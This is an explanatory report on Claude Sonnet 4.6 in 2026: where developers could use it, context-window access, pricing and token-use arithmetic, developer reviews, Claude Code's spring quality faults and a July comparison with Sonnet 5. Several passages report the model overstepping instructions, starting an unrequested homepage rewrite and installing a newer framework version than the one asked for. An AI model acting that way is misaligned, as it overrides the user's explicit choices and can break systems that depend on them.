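Sonnet 4.6 was probably the default model in Claude Code on at least some of the plans that later switched to Sonnet 5. Anthropic announced Sonnet 5 as the new default for Pro, Team Standard and Enterprise subscription seats in *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), and Sonnet 4.6 had been the newest Sonnet until then. The announcement doesn't list the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, presumably because their users started with an Opus model.

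On 5 March, 16 days after launch, Anthropic automatically moved Sonnet 4.5 users on the Pro, Max and Team Premium plans to Sonnet 4.6. This makes later opinions harder to interpret, because some users had not chosen the new model and may not have noticed the switch. The same update made other changes to Claude Code, such as shortening the final reports from subagents, which are helper agents that do parts of a job for a main agent. Developers who noticed different behaviour that week could easily have attributed a change in Claude Code to the model.

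Developers could also choose the model themselves, and Anthropic's *Claude Code model configuration* describes three ways. Typing `/model` during a session opens a menu, and the choice takes effect immediately. Adding `--model` when starting Claude Code sets the model for that session only, and setting an environment variable makes the choice permanent.

Switching models partway through a Claude Code session adds to its cost. Claude Code normally saves money by caching the conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it from scratch at every step. A different model can't use that cache and has to process the whole history again. With a history of 150,000 tokens, switching to Sonnet 4.6 would cost about 45 cents at its standard input price. In April, Anthropic added a warning about this to the `/model` command.

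The cache also lasted an hour for subscribers but only five minutes by default for developers who used an API key or a cloud provider, who had to turn on the one-hour cache themselves. A subscriber could continue at the discounted rate after a 20-minute meeting, while someone using the five-minute cache would pay for the whole conversation again.

### Who could use the million-token context window

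While Sonnet 4.6's million-token context window was in beta, API users had to add a special header to their requests and pay a higher rate for long ones. Anthropic dropped both requirements on 13 March, as it explained in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The input for a 900,000-token request now cost $2.70, the same rate per token as for a 9,000-token request. The company also raised the limit on images or PDF pages from 100 to 600 per request.

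Access in Claude Code was more complicated. On 19 February, Anthropic told Max subscribers that it was removing the million-token version of Sonnet 4.5 from their plan and asked them to switch to Sonnet 4.6, "which now has 1M context". In March, it included the full context window in Max, Team and Enterprise subscriptions, but only for Opus 4.6. Opus users had previously paid for it as "extra usage" on top of their subscription. Anthropic did not announce the same change for Sonnet 4.6, so many subscribers who preferred the cheaper model probably still had to pay extra for very long sessions or let Claude Code summarise them.

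This weakened one of the model's main selling points, since Anthropic had said in the launch announcement that the context window could hold an entire codebase. From March, a Max subscriber with a large project had a good reason to choose Opus 4.6 even if Sonnet 4.6 wrote equally good code.

One customer Anthropic quoted in March said that debugging sessions could lose information with a smaller context window. Claude Code might use more than 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and source code, after which the harness would summarise the conversation and "details vanish". Another customer raised the limit for Opus from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall, so a bigger window can save money even though each request may be longer.

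It is less clear how well Sonnet 4.6 used the larger context window, which helps only if the model can find the relevant lines among hundreds of thousands of others. The text of Anthropic's March announcement lists a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2, a test of recalling details from very long texts, but no score for Sonnet 4.6.

Companies that built on the model set their own context limits, so developers using their tools could not assume they had the window Anthropic advertised. Amazon's coding tool Kiro limited Sonnet 4.6 to a 200,000-token context window until 24 March. On the day Anthropic changed its prices, a Cursor user asked in *Anthropic just announced 1M context GA at standard pricing for Opus 4.6* (2026) when Cursor would reflect the change.

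### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that gives companies access to models from many developers. A company that already uses AWS can pay for Claude on its existing bill and control access with its existing permissions.

AWS added Sonnet 4.6 to Amazon Bedrock on 17 February. Its announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.6 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), attributes to Anthropic the claim that this was the company's best model yet for operating a computer and would let organisations automate browser work with "near-human reliability". AWS itself described the model as approaching Opus 4.6's intelligence at a lower cost, ideal for high-volume coding, and suitable for both lead agents and subagents. It also called Sonnet 4.6 a direct upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 that needed only minor prompt changes. The announcement contains no test results for any of these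 claims.

Prompts were not the only thing developers had to change. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy that resells Anthropic's products, tried the model and published its findings a day after launch in Classmethod's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Programs that called a model by its plain name had to specify an "inference profile" instead, which determines where AWS may process the request. Companies also had to check their access rules, because AWS treats a profile as a separate resource. Classmethod found three profiles:

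| Profile | Where AWS could process requests |
|---|---|
| United States | Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon |
| Japan | Tokyo and Osaka |
| Global | AWS regions worldwide |

The Japanese profile let companies whose data must stay in Japan use the model from the first day. This can determine whether developers at a bank or hospital are allowed to use it at all.

Classmethod listed the same price as Anthropic and did not distinguish between the profiles. It also listed a 50% discount for requests submitted in batches, which a developer could use to have Sonnet 4.6 review a thousand files overnight.

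Classmethod also tested context compaction, a beta feature that summarises long conversations much as Claude Code does. Anthropic announced at launch that Sonnet 4.6 supported it, but the API documentation listed only Opus 4.6. Classmethod set compaction to start at 50,000 tokens, then sent a conversation of 58,601 tokens and asked for a summary. The feature worked on Sonnet 4.6, which condensed the conversation into 389 tokens and then wrote its answer from a context of 479 tokens.

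As Classmethod warned, the summary costs money, but at standard prices compaction added only about 0.7 cents to the 17.6 cents that reading the conversation would have cost anyway. Each later message would resend only the summary's few hundred tokens instead of the full conversation, saving more than 17 cents each time if nothing was cached.

However, the text was unusually easy to summarise. Classmethod had filled the conversation by repeating one short paragraph about Bedrock 800 times, so a summary could shrink it 150-fold without losing any information. A real coding session of the same length might contain dozens of file names, error messages and decisions. The test shows that compaction worked on Bedrock, but not how much information a developer would lose by using it.

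Developers can also run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, though early bugs in these setups could easily have given them the wrong impression of Sonnet 4.6. Until 6 March, some customised Bedrock profiles caused Claude Code to fail with an error about the effort setting. Anthropic also acknowledged that, until 11 March, a subagent assigned to "sonnet" could run on an older version without notice. Developers who were disappointed by their subagents' work through Bedrock in February may therefore have been judging that older version.

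### Perplexity

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, used Sonnet 4.6 mainly to answer questions and operate a browser. On launch day, Latent Space reported that Perplexity had made Sonnet 4.6 the default model for Pro subscribers in the agent built into its Comet browser. The agent can carry out tasks on websites for the user.

Perplexity subscribers could also choose Sonnet 4.6 for Pro Search, which consults three times as many sources as an ordinary search. The help page *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription?*, written when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's latest model, lists Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 Thinking as separate options. Perplexity reserved Opus 4.6 for Max and Enterprise subscribers, so Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest Claude model available to Pro subscribers.

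According to the help page, the thinking version has "notably stronger coding skills". A developer might ask Pro Search what an error message means, or request a function and paste it into a project. Unlike Claude Code, though, Pro Search doesn't open the project's files, edit them or run the tests. Perplexity users' opinions are therefore of little help in judging claims that Sonnet 4.6 reads existing code before changing it and reports test results truthfully.

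### GitHub Copilot and Kiro

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside code editors, in the terminal and on GitHub's website. GitHub (2026) began adding Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February for Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise subscribers. On the Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to enable the model before anyone could select it. GitHub reported that in early testing the model excelled at agentic coding and was particularly successful in search operations. GitHub gave no figures, but its report fits Anthropic's own finding that Sonnet 4.6 was careful about reading files.

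Copilot initially counted prompts instead of tokens. Each prompt to Sonnet 4.6 used one "premium request" from the user's monthly allowance, a rate that GitHub described as tentative. A two-line fix and a long agentic task could therefore use the same share of the allowance. Copilot users had little reason to notice how many tokens the model consumed, while API users would have seen the difference on their bills. By the time Sonnet 5 came out in June, GitHub (2026) was charging for it by usage, at Anthropic's list prices.

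Kiro offered Sonnet 4.6 to its Pro, Pro+ and Power subscribers through data centres in Northern Virginia and Frankfurt. It labelled its support experimental and charged credits at 1.3 times the base rate. Kiro later dropped the experimental label and raised the context limit to 1M tokens (*Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 upgraded to 1M context window*, 2026).

Kiro described the model as approaching Opus 4.6's intelligence "while being more token efficient", but the efficiency claim is doubtful in general. Latent Space reported Artificial Analysis's finding that, on the office-work test GDPval-AA, Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens and Opus 4.6 used 160 million in equivalent settings. Much of Kiro's other praise closely matches AWS's announcement, including the comparison with Opus 4.6 and the point about lead agents and subagents. Kiro and AWS both belong to Amazon, and their descriptions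 probably share a source, so they should not count as two independent opinions.

### Why a listing is weak evidence of quality

Other companies added Sonnet 4.6 quickly, which suggests that they expected customers to ask for it and found it easy to integrate. Willison added both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to his own software on launch day, using Claude Code for most of the work, though he found the details of adaptive thinking "fiddly". A company that can add a model in a day has little reason to be selective about which models it offers.

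These companies also offered many competing models. Perplexity's list included models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Perplexity wrote that up-to-date models mostly perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, and it advised users to try the same query on several. Kiro called its support experimental, presumably because the companies couldn't know on launch day how the model would perform over months of use.

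Making a model the default is stronger evidence of its quality than offering it as an option, because the company has to choose it over the others. Perplexity evidently thought Sonnet 4.6 was a good choice for its browser agent. But companies also choose defaults for their price and speed, and operating a browser takes different skills from writing code.

Usage figures would be more informative, especially from Copilot, where developers could try several models in the same editor, but the launch announcements from AWS, GitHub and Kiro included none. Even good figures would need careful interpretation, because many people use whichever model they are given. For example, the number of people using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code must have risen after 5 March, when Anthropic moved Sonnet 4.5 users to it, whatever they thought of the new model.

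### Availability in December 2026

Developers could still use Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API in early December 2026, but some other services had removed it or limited access. GitHub (2026) scheduled its removal from Copilot for 1 September and suggested Sonnet 5 as the replacement. It exempted individual subscribers on annual plans so that they would still have a Sonnet model. GitHub scheduled Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for removal on the same day, so this looks like routine replacement.

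Since July, administrators of Enterprise plans have been able to control which Claude models and effort levels their users can access, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Developers on the same plan at different companies may therefore have different choices.

Anthropic has promised not to retire Sonnet 4.6 before 17 February 2027, which is a little over ten weeks away. Requests to a retired model fail, so a team whose software calls the model by name would be wise to test a replacement before then.

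## Developers' reports after launch: quality, token use and cost

Developers who tried Sonnet 4.6 in their own projects generally found it better than Sonnet 4.5. Many complaints were about token use, because at high settings the model could use so many tokens that it cost about as much as Opus 4.6. In March and April 2026, developers also complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes it had made to Claude Code, all of which affected Sonnet 4.6.

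### Early experience with the model

Programmers discussed Sonnet 4.6 on Hacker News, a technology forum, the day it was released. Most comments in the launch thread came within hours, and one user objected that judging a model properly takes dozens of conversations and perhaps weeks. The few who had already written code with the model were moderately positive. One of them, jorl17, said it was better than earlier models of its kind but still a long way behind Opus 4.6. Another user built a browser shooting game with it and put the game online, where one player enjoyed it but got bored after about level six. The model could evidently produce a working app, though the game's maker didn't mention how many prompts it took.

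Every, a publisher that also builds AI apps, tested the model more thoroughly within a day of release. Its team had Sonnet 4.6 sort through a backlog of pending code changes, merge branches and write changelogs. The model followed multi-step instructions to the end, without the mid-task mistakes the team would have expected from Sonnet 4.5. The test is some of the best first-hand support for Anthropic's claim about follow-through, because the jobs were real and Every had no early access.

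The same team also saw the model fail in frustrating ways. When asked to plan a homepage redesign, it requested a name for a separate copy of the code to experiment in, then started rewriting the homepage anyway. It also repeatedly failed to solve a configuration problem with MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Opus solved the problem on its first attempt and named the faulty file. One tester decided to keep using Opus for his own work, although he thought Sonnet 4.6 should be the default for many people.

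Claims of much longer runs are second-hand. GYIBB's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Review (2026)*, a page that condenses online opinions into a score, quotes a Hacker News comment from the engineering team at Mocha. The team reported that Sonnet 4.6 ran three to four times longer than Sonnet 4.5 without intervention, and built working apps from one prompt that were about as good as those from Opus models. The apps matter more than the longer runs, because a model can also run longer when it is slow or stuck.

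GYIBB also cites a YouTube commenter who said Sonnet 4.6 "hallucinated as hell" while refactoring a product page in the web framework Next.js, and that it confused pages the framework builds in advance with pages it builds on request. The commenter had to use Opus 4.5 to fix the result. One anecdote can't show how often this happened, but it fits Anthropic's advice to use Opus 4.6 for refactoring a codebase.

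In an early report quoted by Latent Space, a developer described invented function names and badly formatted output from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on tasks where the 4.5 models still worked well. Soon afterwards, the developer wrote that the problem seemed fixed. Anthropic is unlikely to have retrained two models in that time, so the cause was probably in the software that ran them.

### How many tokens it used

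GYIBB also states that Sonnet 4.6 produced 15–45% more output tokens than Sonnet 4.5, but the figure comes from a Hacker News comment by Topfi that was almost certainly about Opus. Topfi was replying to a complaint about Opus 4.6 and mentioned an earlier increase between versions 4.1 and 4.5, and there was an Opus 4.1 but no Sonnet 4.1.

The original comment was also narrower than GYIBB's summary. Topfi saw the increase mainly on prompts that deliberately left out information or asked for a poor solution, and found no significant difference on well-written tasks. Topfi's only remark about Sonnet 4.6 was that its reasoning started out more structured than that of earlier Claude models and then became wordier.

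Artificial Analysis measured Sonnet 4.6 and found a much larger increase. It ran the model on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The table includes both sets of results.

| Model | Output tokens on the index | Cost of running the index | Total tokens on GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74 million | $2,088 | 280 million |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 million | $733 | 58 million |
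| Opus 4.6 | 58 million | $2,486 | 160 million |

On the index, Sonnet 4.6 produced about three times as much output as Sonnet 4.5 and cost nearly three times as much to run, at the same price per token. It cost 16% less to run than Opus 4.6, although its list prices are 40% lower.

Most developers probably saw a smaller increase, because Artificial Analysis ran both 4.6 models at maximum effort, one step above the default. Nearly two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6's output on the index came from a single test of difficult academic questions, which has little to do with programming. However, Artificial Analysis found the same pattern across most of its tests.

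Token use had also risen with Opus. Twelve days earlier, Artificial Analysis had found that Opus 4.6 used about twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5. Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking and the maximum effort setting with Opus 4.6, so token use probably rose in both lines partly for the same reason.

In the launch thread, the developer ceroxylon reported that a fairly simple first request to Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.11, compared with about $0.07 for an average request to Opus 4.6. If both charges were entirely for output, Sonnet would have written about 7,300 tokens and Opus about 2,800. But this compares one request with an average, and the tasks may have differed.

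Cursor's staff warned about such comparisons in *Sonnet Regression July 2026*, a forum thread about a later model. They wrote that ordinary variation can easily look like a twofold difference unless both models get the same prompt with the project in the same state. By that standard, ceroxylon's 57% cost gap is very weak evidence. Artificial Analysis's measurements are much better evidence because every model ran the same tests.

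### Why extra steps cost so much

A model that thinks for longer writes more tokens, and Anthropic bills thinking as output even if the developer never reads it. Higher effort can also lead the model to open more files, run more tests and recheck its work. Each step also adds input charges, because the harness resends the conversation so far to the model.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000 more. The first step sends 20,000 tokens, the second sends 22,000, and so on. After *n* steps, the total input is

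$$20{,}000n + 2{,}000 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The input totals 780,000 tokens for 20 steps and 2.36 million for 40. At $3 per million tokens, doubling the number of steps triples the input bill from $2.34 to $7.08.

Artificial Analysis's figures suggest that this happened in its tests. At $15 per million, Sonnet 4.6's 74 million output tokens cost $1,110, which leaves $978 for input, or about 326 million tokens at $3 per million. The same calculation gives about 119 million input tokens for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 therefore used nearly three times as many input tokens as Sonnet 4.5, and three times as many output tokens.

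Sonnet 4.6 cost slightly more than Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA, both with and without thinking. Extra steps, or longer output at each step, must therefore account for some of its token use.

### When Sonnet 4.6 stopped being cheaper than Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.6 cost three-fifths as much per token as Opus 4.6, at $3 per million input tokens against $5. It was often said to cost a fifth as much as Opus, but that was true only of older Opus models, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis noted that Anthropic cut those prices by two-thirds when it launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Commenters on Hacker News made similar mistakes on launch day, including one who put Sonnet 4.6's price at a third of Opus's before another user corrected the figure.

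The price per token isn't enough to tell which model is cheaper for a particular job. The table shows a job with 200,000 input tokens, and in the last column 90% of the input comes from the cache.

| Model and output | Cost without caching | Cost with 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 20,000 tokens | $0.90 | $0.43 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 29,000 tokens (45% more) | $1.04 | $0.56 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 60,000 tokens (three times as much) | $1.50 | $1.03 |
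| Opus 4.6, 20,000 tokens | $1.50 | $0.72 |

Without caching, the first job costs $0.60 for input and $0.30 for output on Sonnet 4.6. With 45% more output, it would still cost much less than on Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 would have to produce three times as much output for the costs to be equal.

Caching lowers both bills but makes output a larger share of them. Rereading cached text with Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price, according to Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026). Putting new text into a short-lived cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. When most of the input is cached, output makes up about 70% of Sonnet 4.6's bill in this example, up from a third. Sonnet loses its price advantage once it writes about twice as much as Opus 4.6.

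This follows from a simple formula. Let *I* be the cost of Sonnet 4.6's input and *O* the cost of its output if it wrote as much as Opus 4.6. Opus charges five-thirds as much for both. The two bills are equal when Sonnet writes *m* times as much as Opus, where

$$m = \frac{5}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{I}{O}$$

Without caching, *I* is twice *O* and *m* is 3. If input cost nothing, *m* would fall to 1.67.

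Real coding sessions can differ greatly from this example, because an agent may reread the same history dozens of times. In *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, Christie (2026) analysed 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks with the two Opus models. Output made up about 7% of the cost, and cache reads and writes made up nearly all the rest. Opus 4.6 produced two and a half times as much output as Opus 4.5, but its average task cost only 5% more.

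On Christie's average task, Opus 4.6 read about 792,000 tokens from the cache, added 48,000 to it and produced 2,300 tokens of output. The same tokens would have cost about 45 cents at Sonnet 4.6's prices, including about three cents for output. Producing 45% more output would have added less than two cents. With its other token use unchanged, Sonnet would have had to produce about ten times as much output as Opus to cost as much.

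For a developer with sessions like Christie's, extra steps are therefore a bigger cost concern than long answers, because they make the model read more. If Sonnet 4.6's input and output increase in the same proportion, it becomes more expensive than Opus 4.6 once it uses more than 1.67 times as many tokens. On GDPval-AA it used 1.75 times as many, so its total cost was slightly higher.

Every's estimate of its own savings also depends on token use. Every had been spending up to $1,000 a day on Opus for its writing tool, Spiral, and expected Sonnet 4.6 to cut that roughly in half. A $1,000 bill would fall to $600 at equal token use, but wouldn't fall at all if Sonnet used two-thirds more tokens.

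Until Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long requests in March, Sonnet 4.6 cost $6 per million input tokens and $22.50 per million output tokens on requests with more than 200,000 input tokens. That input price was higher than Opus 4.6's ordinary rate of $5. Willison noted that OpenAI and Google still charged extra for long requests.

In Artificial Analysis's test of terminal coding, Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, so developers with similar tasks could have got better results from Sonnet for slightly less money. But Opus 4.6 led in Anthropic's own terminal results, so a team choosing between the models would have had to try both on its own work.

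### Why subscribers ran out of usage

Developers with a Claude subscription pay a fixed price, so high token use makes them reach their usage limits sooner. Reports about Sonnet 4.6 conflict. GYIBB quotes the YouTuber Matthew Berman saying that it used up his session allowance "twice as fast", the opposite of what he had expected. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports that Anthropic's Lydia Hallie said Opus used up limits roughly twice as fast as Sonnet 4.6 and recommended Sonnet to people who kept running out.

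Both could be right, since Hallie was presumably describing typical use, while Berman was using the model in OpenClaw, a separate agent that might give it long tasks or many steps. Hallie attributed the complaints mainly to tighter limits at busy times and to sessions with very long contexts. She advised users to start fresh sessions and switch off extended thinking when they didn't need it.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts as bcherny (2026), gave a related explanation on Hacker News in mid-April, writing that returning to a very long session was expensive once its cache had expired. Cherny also found that a surprising number of users were running many agents or automated jobs in the background, perhaps through plugins, without realising how much these consumed.

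In the discussion of y42's *I Cancelled Claude* (2026), one user wrote that Sonnet at medium effort had worked for 53 minutes, used the entire session allowance and some paid extra usage, then stopped with an error because its response had exceeded 32,000 output tokens. The user didn't give a version, but Sonnet 4.6 was the newest Sonnet at the time.

The error came from a limit in Claude Code, which the user could raise. Sonnet 4.6 itself could produce up to 128,000 tokens in a response. At API prices, 32,000 output tokens cost 48 cents, so the final response probably didn't use up most of the allowance. Earlier steps might have used far more, and another commenter suggested that the run had taken place during a busy period, when limits were tighter.

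Developers met similar errors outside Claude Code. In *Claude agents (Sonnet/Opus 4.6 thinking) frequently hit "maximum token output exceed" error*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 stopped partway through long files they had previously completed. The agent retried automatically and often hit the same error. Sonnet 4.6 may have been writing too much, but a harness that repeats a failed request unchanged wastes tokens with any model.

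### Claude Code's problems in March and April

By April, complaints about quality had become as prominent as those about limits. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic named three causes, all involving Sonnet 4.6.

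| Change to Claude Code | Dates | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Anthropic restored high effort |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | Version 2.1.101 |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Anthropic removed the instruction in version 2.1.116 |

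Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, but users noticed the difference. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at medium.

Anthropic moved many Sonnet 4.5 users to Sonnet 4.6 the day after this change, so those who didn't adjust the setting first used the new model at reduced effort. The complaints make Anthropic's launch claim of strong performance at any effort look somewhat optimistic, but they also concerned Opus 4.6 and don't show how much worse Sonnet 4.6 became.

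The second fault affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits are available at each step. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the developer came back, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, Claude Code kept deleting it on every turn after that, leaving only the latest block.

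A model in that state still had a record of its file changes but not its reasons for them. For example, if it had left an old function in place because another program depended on it, it might delete the function as unused code after losing that reasoning. The constant deletion of reasoning also changed the text that Claude Code sent to the model, which prevented full use of the cache. Anthropic believes this explains the reports of usage limits running out too quickly.

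The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic added it to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave no figure for Sonnet 4.6. A 100-word limit also leaves an agent little room to explain what it changed and what it didn't test.

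These faults were in Claude Code rather than in the model. Anthropic said its API was unaffected, so developers who used Sonnet 4.6 through another company's harness should not have experienced them. Anyone running Claude Code would have been exposed, even with their own API key. Willison (2026), discussing Anthropic's explanation, agreed that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models did not cause them.

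It is therefore hard to judge the model from that spring's opinions of Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. At least one of the three changes was in force on about 43 of the 63 days between its release and 20 April. Some of the criticism clearly does apply to the model, though, because Every saw it start an unrequested rewrite and get stuck on a configuration problem in February, before the first change.

Anthropic's account also partly supports users who had felt ignored. In mid-April, Cherny wrote that the team had ruled out harness faults as a cause of the unusually fast token use. Eleven days later, Anthropic blamed the problem on a harness bug that it had fixed two days before Cherny's post. Its engineers had struggled to reproduce the bug because two unrelated experiments hid it. Fortune quoted users who felt "gaslit" and one who still doubted that Anthropic had found all the problems.

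People who have problems with a model have more reason to post than people who don't, so the number of complaints can't show what share of users had problems. Complaints about one model can also put developers off another. In the launch thread, andrewchilds cited reports that Opus 4.6 used five to ten times as many tokens as Opus 4.5. He decided to avoid Sonnet 4.6 too until Anthropic responded, though he gave no measurements of that model.

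### A repeated test in July

Microsoft provided more systematic evidence in July, when Waldek Mastykarz compared Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 in GitHub Copilot. He ran each model five times on each of 15 tasks. Both models used their default reasoning levels, and another AI model graded the results. Because he used Copilot, the faults in Claude Code that spring could not have affected the results.

Twelve of the tasks involved designing software systems for Microsoft's cloud. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 both completed 75% of these, but Sonnet 4.6 followed established conventions more often, scoring 90% to Sonnet 5's 78%. Its token use was also more predictable. On straightforward tasks, most of its runs used between 14,000 and 45,000 tokens, while Sonnet 5 used anywhere from 16,000 to 6.6 million on the same prompt. This is relevant to Anthropic's claim of consistency, but Anthropic had compared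 Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 4.5, which Mastykarz didn't test.

The other three tasks were upgrades to existing projects, which are closer to the refactoring that developers had complained about. Sonnet 4.6 attempted the right task in nine of 15 runs and Sonnet 5 in all 15. In five of Sonnet 4.6's six failures, the user asked for version 1.22.0 of a Microsoft framework, but the model found version 1.22.1 in the documentation and installed that instead.

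This is a clear failure to follow instructions, and it happened every time. A developer may need the older version because another part of the system doesn't yet support the newer one. Anthropic found a similar problem before release, when the model relied on misleading project notes.

Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 5 got the configuration right in any of the upgrades. Mastykarz identified seven necessary changes that the documentation didn't mention, and neither model worked them out. Sonnet 5 cost $2.01 per upgrade, compared with $0.55 for Sonnet 4.6, but it was slightly cheaper on the design tasks, at $0.47 compared with $0.54.

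On its index, Artificial Analysis also found that Sonnet 5, the next model, used about 40% more output tokens per task at maximum effort than Sonnet 4.6. By July, developers who had complained in February about Sonnet 4.6's token use could recommend it as the more economical choice.
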